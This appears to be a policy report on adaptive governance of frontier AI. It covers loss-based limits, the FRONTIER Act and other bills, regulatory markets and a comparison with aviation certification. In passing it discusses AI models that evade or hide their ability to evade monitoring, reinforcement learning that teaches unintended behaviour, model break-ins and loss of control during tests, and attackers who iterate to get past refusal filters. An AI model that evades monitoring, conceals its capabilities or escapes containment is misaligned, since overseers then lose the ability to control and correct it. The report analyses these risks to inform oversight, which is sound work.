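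凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but raised three objections to limits based on loss. Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

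Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

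These are good arguments against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each covers something that loss misses, but none is easy to measure. Tests of overall capability become too easy as models improve, a model that is good at evading monitoring may also hide that ability, and METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely.

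Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's loss figures come from its main evaluation dataset, so a shared limit would need a common test text that no developer had trained on. Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A loss figure doesn't measure that, so someone would also have to test the monitoring.

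## How could a regulator change its rules as fast as AI changes?

Any trigger that legislators write into law will eventually measure the wrong thing, as compute thresholds are starting to do. Congress is usually too slow to replace an outdated trigger, so adaptive governance needs an institution that can. Governments have tried several ways of updating rules quickly in other fields, with mixed results.

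### Delegation and scheduled reviews

The most common method is to pass a broad statute and let an agency fill in the details. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air pollution limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The agency first limited airborne particles of all sizes. As researchers learned that smaller particles get deeper into the lungs, it could change its limits without a vote in Congress. It switched in 1987 to particles of up to 10 micrometers, and in 1997 it added a limit for those of up to 2.5 micrometers.

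An agency may leave a rule unchanged even when it has the power to revise it, so in 1977 Congress ordered the EPA to review its air limits at least every five years. The agency has often been late. Its 1997 limit came ten years after the previous revision, and only after the American Lung Association had sued and a court had set a deadline. A review date is therefore most useful if outsiders can enforce it. Five years would also be far too long for AI, because at the rate METR currently estimates, the length of task that models can complete would double more than 16 times between reviews.

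In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University distinguish two ways for a rule to change. Under discretionary adaptation, officials study new evidence and decide what to do. Under automatic adaptation, the rule changes by a formula set in advance. For example, a compute threshold could fall every year by the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. Each change would take effect without a hearing or a new decision that lobbyists could try to influence. But if efficiency gains sped up or slowed down, the formula would become inaccurate and someone would have to correct it.

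### Rules that start at once and rules that expire

An American agency with "good cause" to hurry can put an interim rule into force at once and take public comments afterward. Similarly, under workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue a standard that applies immediately when workers face a "grave danger", and it is then supposed to issue a permanent one within six months.

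In November 2021 the agency used this power to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule about two months later because Congress had not clearly given a workplace agency power over a general public health risk. An AI agency that relied on an old statute to act quickly could have the same problem.

Sunset clauses, which Dickinson and Frazier recommend, force a review even if the agency and the companies it regulates don't want one. But legislators can let a useful law lapse for unrelated reasons. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share information about hacking threats without antitrust liability. Its long-term renewal has stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year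 preemption of state laws* (2026).

Emergency powers can have expiry dates too. When the Drug Enforcement Administration finds an imminent hazard to public safety, it can ban a new drug for two years, plus one more if needed. Chemists got around bans on particular variants of fentanyl by making slightly different ones, so in 2018 the agency temporarily banned the whole class. Congress extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. The expiry date made legislators keep reconsidering the ban, but it did not end it. An AI developer could get around a ban in a similar way, by fine-tuning a banned model and calling the result a new one.

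### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few companies try a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, and uses the results to decide what the rules should be. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 to let companies test new financial products on a limited number of real customers. This is learning by doing, as in Gans's model, but the sandbox limits how many people can be harmed.

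A sandbox would suit an AI system that gives mortgage advice, but not a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because a single customer might be enough to cause a disaster. For that kind of danger, a regulator would have to test the model before any outside customer got access.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more radical arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government sets a required outcome and licenses private companies to achieve it. Each AI developer must buy oversight from one of these companies, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks their results and takes away the licenses of those that fail. For self-driving cars, the required outcome could be a maximum rate of serious crashes, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve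 it.

Private regulators could make oversight adapt much faster. A private regulator that invents a better test can start using it without a public rulemaking, and it can pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for a developer. The government still needs experts, but fewer of them.

The obvious weakness is that developers may prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the same problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the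 researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

So private oversight can work if the regulated company does not control the overseer's income. But the Gujarat researchers could measure the smoke themselves, and nobody can check an AI evaluator's predictions about catastrophes in the same way. A government can count car crashes, but it would have no engineered pandemics to count until one happened, so it would have to judge private regulators by their methods or by smaller failures they should have noticed.

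### How often do regulators plan to learn?

In a 2010 survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for what they call planned adaptation. A program qualifies only if it revises its rules when relevant knowledge improves and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. They found few programs that qualified. The EPA's air limits are a good example, because the agency pays for research on how pollution affects health and has outside scientists advise on each review.

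The survey is evidence that agencies seldom adapt in this way by default, but it doesn't show that planned adaptation fails where a legislature requires it. McCray and his colleagues also did not test whether the adaptive programs saved more lives than ordinary ones.

The rarity fits Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's point that institutions tend to keep the rules they have. In The Regulatory Review, they propose that regulators gather evidence continuously, from the first draft of a rule onward, and "learn how to learn" by examining and improving their own methods. For example, an AI regulator could compare its test results each year with the incidents that followed, and drop the tests that had given no warning. An agency has little reason to advertise that its tests failed, so a statute could require it to publish the comparison.

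### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a Great American AI Act that includes a version of regulatory markets. Under the draft, CAISI, a federal center for AI standards, would license "independent verification organizations". Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. These organizations would check whether developers followed their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough.

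The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, but only for three years. The time limit would have given Congress a reason to return to the subject, and would have let states regulate AI development again if it didn't. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, still told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". LawAI, a legal think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

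Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would then review the requirements at least once a year. That schedule is ambitious for federal rulemaking.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much less adaptive about which models it covers. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary would have to review that number every two years, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, but could only raise it. At the rate of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ by the first review, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to match. A threshold that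 can only rise presumably reassures small companies that the agency will not gradually extend its reach. Legislators could reassure them just as well with revenue and spending limits, which the bill already uses for its heavier duties.

Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. To get a license, an evaluator would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the government would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete. The evaluator would report at least every six months. If new information overturned one of its earlier findings, it would have to file another report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce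 within 72 hours.

This is the fastest part of the bill once it is running, but it would start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first license to hire an evaluator. Even if the government issued that license as soon as the rules were ready, the two periods add up to about 18 months, or five doublings at METR's current rate. The bill punishes developers for refusing an assessment, withholding access or misreporting what they did, but it has no specific penalty for ignoring the evaluator's recommendations. The Under Secretary could issue rules on when developers must take corrective action, and the evaluator's warnings would give the government grounds for an emergency order.

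The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including a model that the developer uses only internally. A first, provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This deals with the fentanyl problem in advance.

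The FRONTIER Act handles incidents better than California's SB 53, which did not cover the OpenAI break-in. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anybody was hurt. But the bill contained no rule on isolating models during tests. In August, a month after it was introduced, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing to add containment language because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A regulator with wider powers might have filled that gap by issuing a rule.

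The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws is no longer limited to three years. It would now be permanent, but it covers less ground, mainly transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones it would override. Each state law is an experiment that other states can learn from. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but if the federal version turned out badly, no state could try a different one. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so the next Congress may start from a different text.

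### Other proposals in Congress

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would start with compulsory testing and use the results to shape permanent rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company. The bill would also require a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification and possibly licensing, according to the text on congress.wiki. This is a reasonable answer to the knowledge problem because the government would learn about the models before deciding how to regulate them permanently. But Congress would presumably have to act again to carry out most of the plan.

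Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles on October 7. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for frontier models and update them as risks change, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Models that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer scrutiny. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, according to an aide, enforcement was still undecided. With Democrats taking over the Senate, Cantwell could return as the committee's chair, so her principles may matter despite their lack of detail.

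On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law and said it was built to adapt. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, it would keep the states as a second source of new ideas, but companies would have more rules to follow.

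| Proposal | How it would adapt | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed evaluators; override of state laws ends after three years | Discussion draft, June; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly review of framework rules; evaluators with up-to-date methods; emergency orders that lapse | Introduced July 23 and sent to committee; revisions from Trahan in November |
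| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Test results feed a plan for permanent rules | Introduced in 2025; sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
| Cantwell's principles | A federal institute updates standards; continuous testing | Published October 7, without bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power; states can add stronger rules | Outline published November 19; bill text to follow |

Two narrower bills address parts of the problem. Representative Ted Lieu's would make companies build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bill text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.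 Because this definition doesn't use a compute threshold, it can't go out of date the way a number does, but a developer may not know whether a model qualifies until somebody has tested it.

None of these proposals was law in early December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

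### Too much discretion

A power to change rules quickly is also easier to abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model that posed a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The danger would have to be "present or impending". A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could interpret those words loosely enough to stop its model.

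The bill's safeguards are mainly procedural. The Secretary would have to justify a final order in writing, notify Congress of any order within three days, and carry the burden of proof at any hearing the company requested. Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage improvisation like the administration's use of export powers against Anthropic in June. But the government could still use other laws if it cited a smaller or less immediate danger.

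Companies would have less protection in the first weeks. They could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A mistaken order could therefore cost a developer up to 45 days of sales. That seems acceptable if officials use the power rarely and for dangers on this scale, because a court case might otherwise outlast the emergency.

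### Capture by industry

In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set mandatory standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly do this, because the government would set minimum requirements but each company would write its own framework and choose its own evaluator. Few companies are large enough to need an evaluator, so an evaluator that lost a client over a harsh report might not find another.

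Supporters can point out that evaluators would have to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding. An evaluator would also lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a strong reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. That protection may be necessary to attract them, though it would remove another reason to be careful.

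The Gujarat experiment suggests that a better protection is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the market for evaluators and on threats to their independence. These reports would help Congress notice capture, but only after it had started.

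Frequent revision also gives industry more chances to lobby, and large companies can afford to take part in every yearly review. A fixed statute attracts lobbying too, because a single win may last for decades.

### Rules that keep moving

Companies complain, with some reason, that they cannot plan around rules that change every year. How much this matters depends on what changes. A developer that knows it will always have to pay for an outside test of biological risks can budget for it, even if the questions are new each time. Planning is much harder if the developer can't tell whether it will need permission to release the model at all. A good adaptive law would therefore keep the main duties fixed, change the technical details on a known schedule, and state in advance what would trigger stricter requirements.

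An agency that can revise its rules when the science changes can also revise them after a change of president, and political reversals are harder to plan for. In 2024 the EPA tightened its yearly limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The next year, under a new administration, it asked a court to throw out the new limit.

### Not enough experts

An agency needs staff who understand its tests well enough to update them. CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. The Great American AI Act would have raised it to $100 million and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That is still far less than the largest developers spend, but it would pay for a serious team.

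The FRONTIER Act has no such budget. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the office that would have to write the rules and license the evaluators. The bill doesn't authorize money for the office's main work or give it special hiring powers, and its registration fees would go toward registration costs. Somebody in government would still have to know enough to tell when an evaluator's methods are obsolete, even though expert panels could advise the Under Secretary and the evaluators would do most of the technical work. This is the easiest of the objections to remedy, since Congress could restore the money and hiring powers from the June draft.

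### Courts and presidents

Two Supreme Court decisions have made adaptive regulation harder. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so agencies could stretch old laws to fit new technologies. In one of the two decisions, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If a regulator interpreted "loss of control" to include a model's break-in during a test, a court could now reject that interpretation after years of uncertainty.

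The Court also said that Congress may still give an agency discretion openly, in which case judges mainly check that the agency stays within its limits. The FRONTIER Act does this in places, such as where it requires the Under Secretary to update the framework rules as he or she "determines to be necessary or appropriate". Under *Loper Bright*, legislators have to decide in advance which parts of a law should be flexible and say so clearly. That is difficult for a technology they don't understand well, but they can at least delegate the choice of tests and the definition of an incident.

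*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) arose from President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Since 1935, Congress had been able to create commissions whose members a president could remove only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The decision weakened that protection, which was one of the main ways legislators could shield an AI regulator from political pressure.

The decision probably changes little for the FRONTIER Act, because its regulator would be an ordinary Commerce Department official with no special protection from being fired. Private evaluators may now be more valuable, since a president cannot fire them. But the Under Secretary could still revoke their licenses, and would answer to a Secretary whom the president can dismiss. Both decisions would affect automatic rules less. If the statute lowered the compute threshold by a fixed percentage every year, no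 official would have to decide to lower it, and judges would have little to interpret.

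## What would an aviation-style regime for AI require, and where does the comparison fail?

The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and emergency orders resemble powers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used for decades, and Amodei names the FAA as his model. Aviation safety also relies on independent crash investigators, who get less attention in the AI debate, and on knowledge of physics and materials that has no equivalent in AI.

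### How the FAA approves and grounds aircraft

To sell a new airliner, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the manufacturer to submit the design with test reports and calculations showing that it meets the safety standards, and to let the FAA run any tests it considers necessary. Nobody may alter the aircraft between the company's own checks and the FAA's tests. If the design complies and has no unsafe feature, the manufacturer is "entitled" to the certificate, so officials can't refuse it because they dislike the company. A large enough change to the design requires a new certificate.

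Some of the standards are numerical. Under the current rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if an aircraft's systems should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each failure has to be 100 times rarer than that.

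When a design has a feature that the standards didn't anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements intended to make that one product as safe as the ordinary rules would. British regulators can also write them when the intended use is unconventional or similar products have revealed a new hazard, according to the CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*.

After approval, manufacturers must report engine failures, fires and other listed faults within 24 hours of confirming them, even if nobody was hurt. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft with the same problem. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded all 737-9s with such panels until operators had inspected them. It estimated that 144 US aircraft were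 affected, and it skipped the usual public comment because of the danger to passengers (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2024).

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes and recommends changes. It doesn't write the safety rules, so its investigators can criticize the FAA without judging their own work.

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, test pilots and other specialists, but they can't check everything. The agency therefore delegates some checks to outsiders, as federal regulators have done since the 1920s. Today these outsiders include employees of the manufacturers, so a Boeing engineer can act for the FAA when approving part of a Boeing aircraft. The FAA says this isn't self-certification, because it supervises the work and stays directly involved in testing new technology.

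### Crashes and the laws that followed

Congress first required the government to certify aircraft in 1926, at the industry's urging. Fatal accidents were routine, and aviation leaders thought their business could not reach its potential without federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *Brief History*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The 1926 law shows that safety rules can benefit an industry while protecting the public, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's proposal would do both.

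Later reforms tended to follow crashes. A 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938 Congress created a new aviation authority with its own board to investigate accidents. But from 1940 a single body wrote safety rules and investigated accidents. In 1958 Congress gave the rule-writing to a new agency, the FAA, and in 1967 the NTSB took over investigations.

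On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Air traffic had more than doubled since the end of World War II, and the government had done little to prevent midair collisions. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the agency's creation.

Planning had begun before the collision, however. *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, recounts that President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis as an adviser on aviation facilities in February 1956. Curtis's 1957 report proposed an independent aviation agency by 1959. Congress acted only after two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, in the spring of 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on May 21, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23. The crashes created the political will,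 but Congress could pass the law in about three months because others had already worked out what the agency should look like. Legislators who want more evidence before regulating AI could still have someone design the regulator now.

### What the 737 MAX revealed about delegation

Boeing's 737 MAX was a major redesign of an older 737, and the FAA approved it by amending the older aircraft's certificate, a process that took about five years. Two of the new aircraft still crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

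FAA engineers and pilots tested MCAS in flight without knowing everything Boeing knew about it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Boeing had also classified an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. That classification allowed weaker protection against a sensor failure. An AI developer could also underestimate how dangerous its own model is, or deceive regulators about it, and outside testers would have trouble noticing if they relied on the company to tell them what to look for.

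The FAA was also slow to use the power it had. After the first crash, an internal analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, as a House committee disclosed in 2019. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. About four months later, a second MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, 2019, after China and the European Union had done so, and lifted the ban in November 2020, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737–8 and Boeing Company Model 737–9 Airplanes* (2020). This case is awkward for the evidence-bound approach because the regulator delayed grounding the fleet even though it had a known defect, a crash and a numerical forecast of more.

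The FAA still lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work, but under tighter rules. Since 2022, manufacturers must investigate and report any interference with these employees, and the employees can speak to the agency directly at any time. An AI law could adopt the same rule without adding much burden.

### Three proposals from June 2026

Three plans published within nine days in June 2026 each contain some parts of aviation's regulatory system: Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and the White House's Executive Order 14409.

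| | Aircraft | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's framework | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | FAA approves the design | Developer's own tests | Compulsory government evaluation | Voluntary government access |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, in several possible forms | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 24 hours | 15 days | Not specified | No reporting duty |
| Use inside the company | Test flights need permission | Risk reports every six months | Periodic outside assessments | No rule |

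Anthropic's rules would cover only developers that meet its criteria for training compute and for AI revenue or research spending. These developers would test their models for the four dangers on Amodei's list. A developer would publish the results when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. Every six months, it would also publish a report on the risks that remained after its precautions. The public version would have to contain enough information for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

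Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review that includes any disagreements. The evaluator would be more independent than a Boeing employee doing FAA work. But the framework would not require developers to wait for this review before releasing a new model, so it is less like type certification than Amodei suggests in his essay.

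The power to block models is the least settled part. In one version, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

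The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models until it had corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use, which would be much like grounding a fleet. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options for legislators and would accept a lighter system at first.

It also offers safeguards against abuse. Legislators could make the agency go to court to impose any penalty. For imminent dangers, the agency could take temporary measures, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Legislators could also require equal treatment of equally capable models, give developers a fast appeal, and forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it would always need one of the four grounds. That last safeguard would make political punishment harder, but if government scientists found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both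 missed, the agency could do nothing until one of them changed its mind. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the 737-9s on its own judgment. The problem would disappear if a government agency did the evaluations itself, which Anthropic considers the ideal arrangement.

Anthropic's incident rules are weaker than the FAA's and define incidents more narrowly. The FAA counts an engine failure as an incident even if the aircraft lands safely, and it requires manufacturers to report certain defects that could cause an accident but haven't yet. Anthropic's framework also has no counterpart to the NTSB, so after a break-in like those of 2026, the public would still depend heavily on the developer's account of what went wrong.

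The second half of the framework concerns resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. Its recommendations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling reusable respirators, and keeping spare equipment for power and water companies. Aircraft certification doesn't need an equivalent because an uncertified airliner can't easily enter American airspace unnoticed, whereas a dangerous AI model from a foreign or unregulated developer could reach Americans over the internet.

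Unlike Anthropic's plan, OpenAI's includes a check before release. Once CAISI, the federal center for AI standards, had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before the public got them. But it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been evaluated. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but the ban would not cover systems that had been evaluated and done badly.

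Khan (2026) argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one, in a critique that shares the title *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* with OpenAI's document. The deadline rule is the weakest part, because the process would restrain developers least when the evaluators were most overworked. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She grants the value of not letting a single government censor decide what gets released, but points out that legal liability can't undo a catastrophe. She also questions the plan's reliance on a new industry of private assessors. The FAA delegates because it has far too much to check, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could perhaps assess them directly.

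Executive Order 14409 is weaker still. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organizations that get it early to strengthen their defenses. For Claude Mythos Preview, that period would have fallen in the month before Anthropic gave the model to those organizations. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and general release, and no standard that a model has to meet. Some descriptions make the order sound stronger than it is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), for example, refers to a "pre-release review window", which a reader could take to mean a review before public release.

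The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Voluntary testing already existed. Anthropic's *Policy* page says the company submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment.

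### Failure rates that nobody can calculate

Engineers can't verify the billion-hour standard through test flights. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion flight hours without one, which is roughly 340,000 years. So they calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This works because engineers can measure how often each part fails and understand how the parts interact.

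Nobody can do this for a frontier model. It has no parts with known failure rates, and its safeguards may not fail independently, since a trick that gets past one filter may also get past the next. Developers have to rely on tests, which support much weaker claims. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses every time. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. But if the rate were just below that, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could still expect nearly ten successes. Real attackers also change their approach after each refusal, so they could succeed more often than the testers estimated.

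Aviation's method of granting permission gradually might transfer better. Twin-engine airliners may fly far from an airport only if their engines are reliable enough. For routes up to two hours from an airport, manufacturers must help airlines keep engine shutdowns in flight to one per 20,000 engine-hours at first. The limit is one per 50,000 for routes up to three hours away, and one per 100,000 beyond that. A regulator could let AI agents run an office's accounts before they run a power grid, and widen their permissions as their record improved. This would suit common and fairly small failures, but it would be useless for engineered pandemics, because the aim is to prevent even the first one, which would leave no record to learn from.

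### Products that keep changing

A type certificate applies to one design, down to its materials and dimensions. AI developers often change a model after testing it, for example by retraining it, adjusting its filters or connecting it to new tools. A model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can operate other computers. Evaluators can't repeat every test after every change, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. OpenAI would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. The 737 MAX shows how hard this is, because the FAA had a similar rule and still approved the aircraft as a variation on an old design.

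Aviation certification would also be too slow for AI. An amended certificate typically takes three to five years. At METR's current estimate, the length of task that AI models can complete would double ten times in three years. The FAA judges an airliner largely by the standards in force when the manufacturer applied, and an application can stay valid for five years. That is fair to manufacturers, who have to plan around the rules, but a test of an AI model's hacking ability would be useless after five years.

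An aircraft's flight manual lists its operating limits, and testers can check that the aircraft is safe within them. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for homework, surgery notes and programming. Special conditions would not easily solve this problem. They work in aviation because most of the aircraft is familiar and the ordinary rules set a level of safety to match. In AI, nearly everything would need special conditions, and there is no agreed level of safety.

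An AI model can be easier to withdraw from use than an aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer within minutes, without tracking down owners and inspecting each copy. But if the developer has published the weights, no order can take all the downloaded copies out of use.

### Misuse and danger inside the company

Regulators certify aircraft mostly on the assumption that the crew wants to land safely. The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on September 11, 2001 had no design fault that would have grounded them. The United States has tackled hijacking mainly through measures such as armed guards and airport screening, and a separate agency has been responsible for aviation security since 2002. Two of Anthropic's four dangers, cyberattacks and biological weapons, come largely from deliberate misuse. An AI regulator would therefore have to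 do the work of both the agency that certifies aircraft and the one that handles security, and it could fail a model that worked perfectly because people might misuse it.

Theft also matters more with AI than with airliners, because someone who steals model weights can run as many copies of the model as their computers allow. Anthropic's framework would therefore require developers to protect weights against outsiders and their own staff, and to test those defenses regularly.

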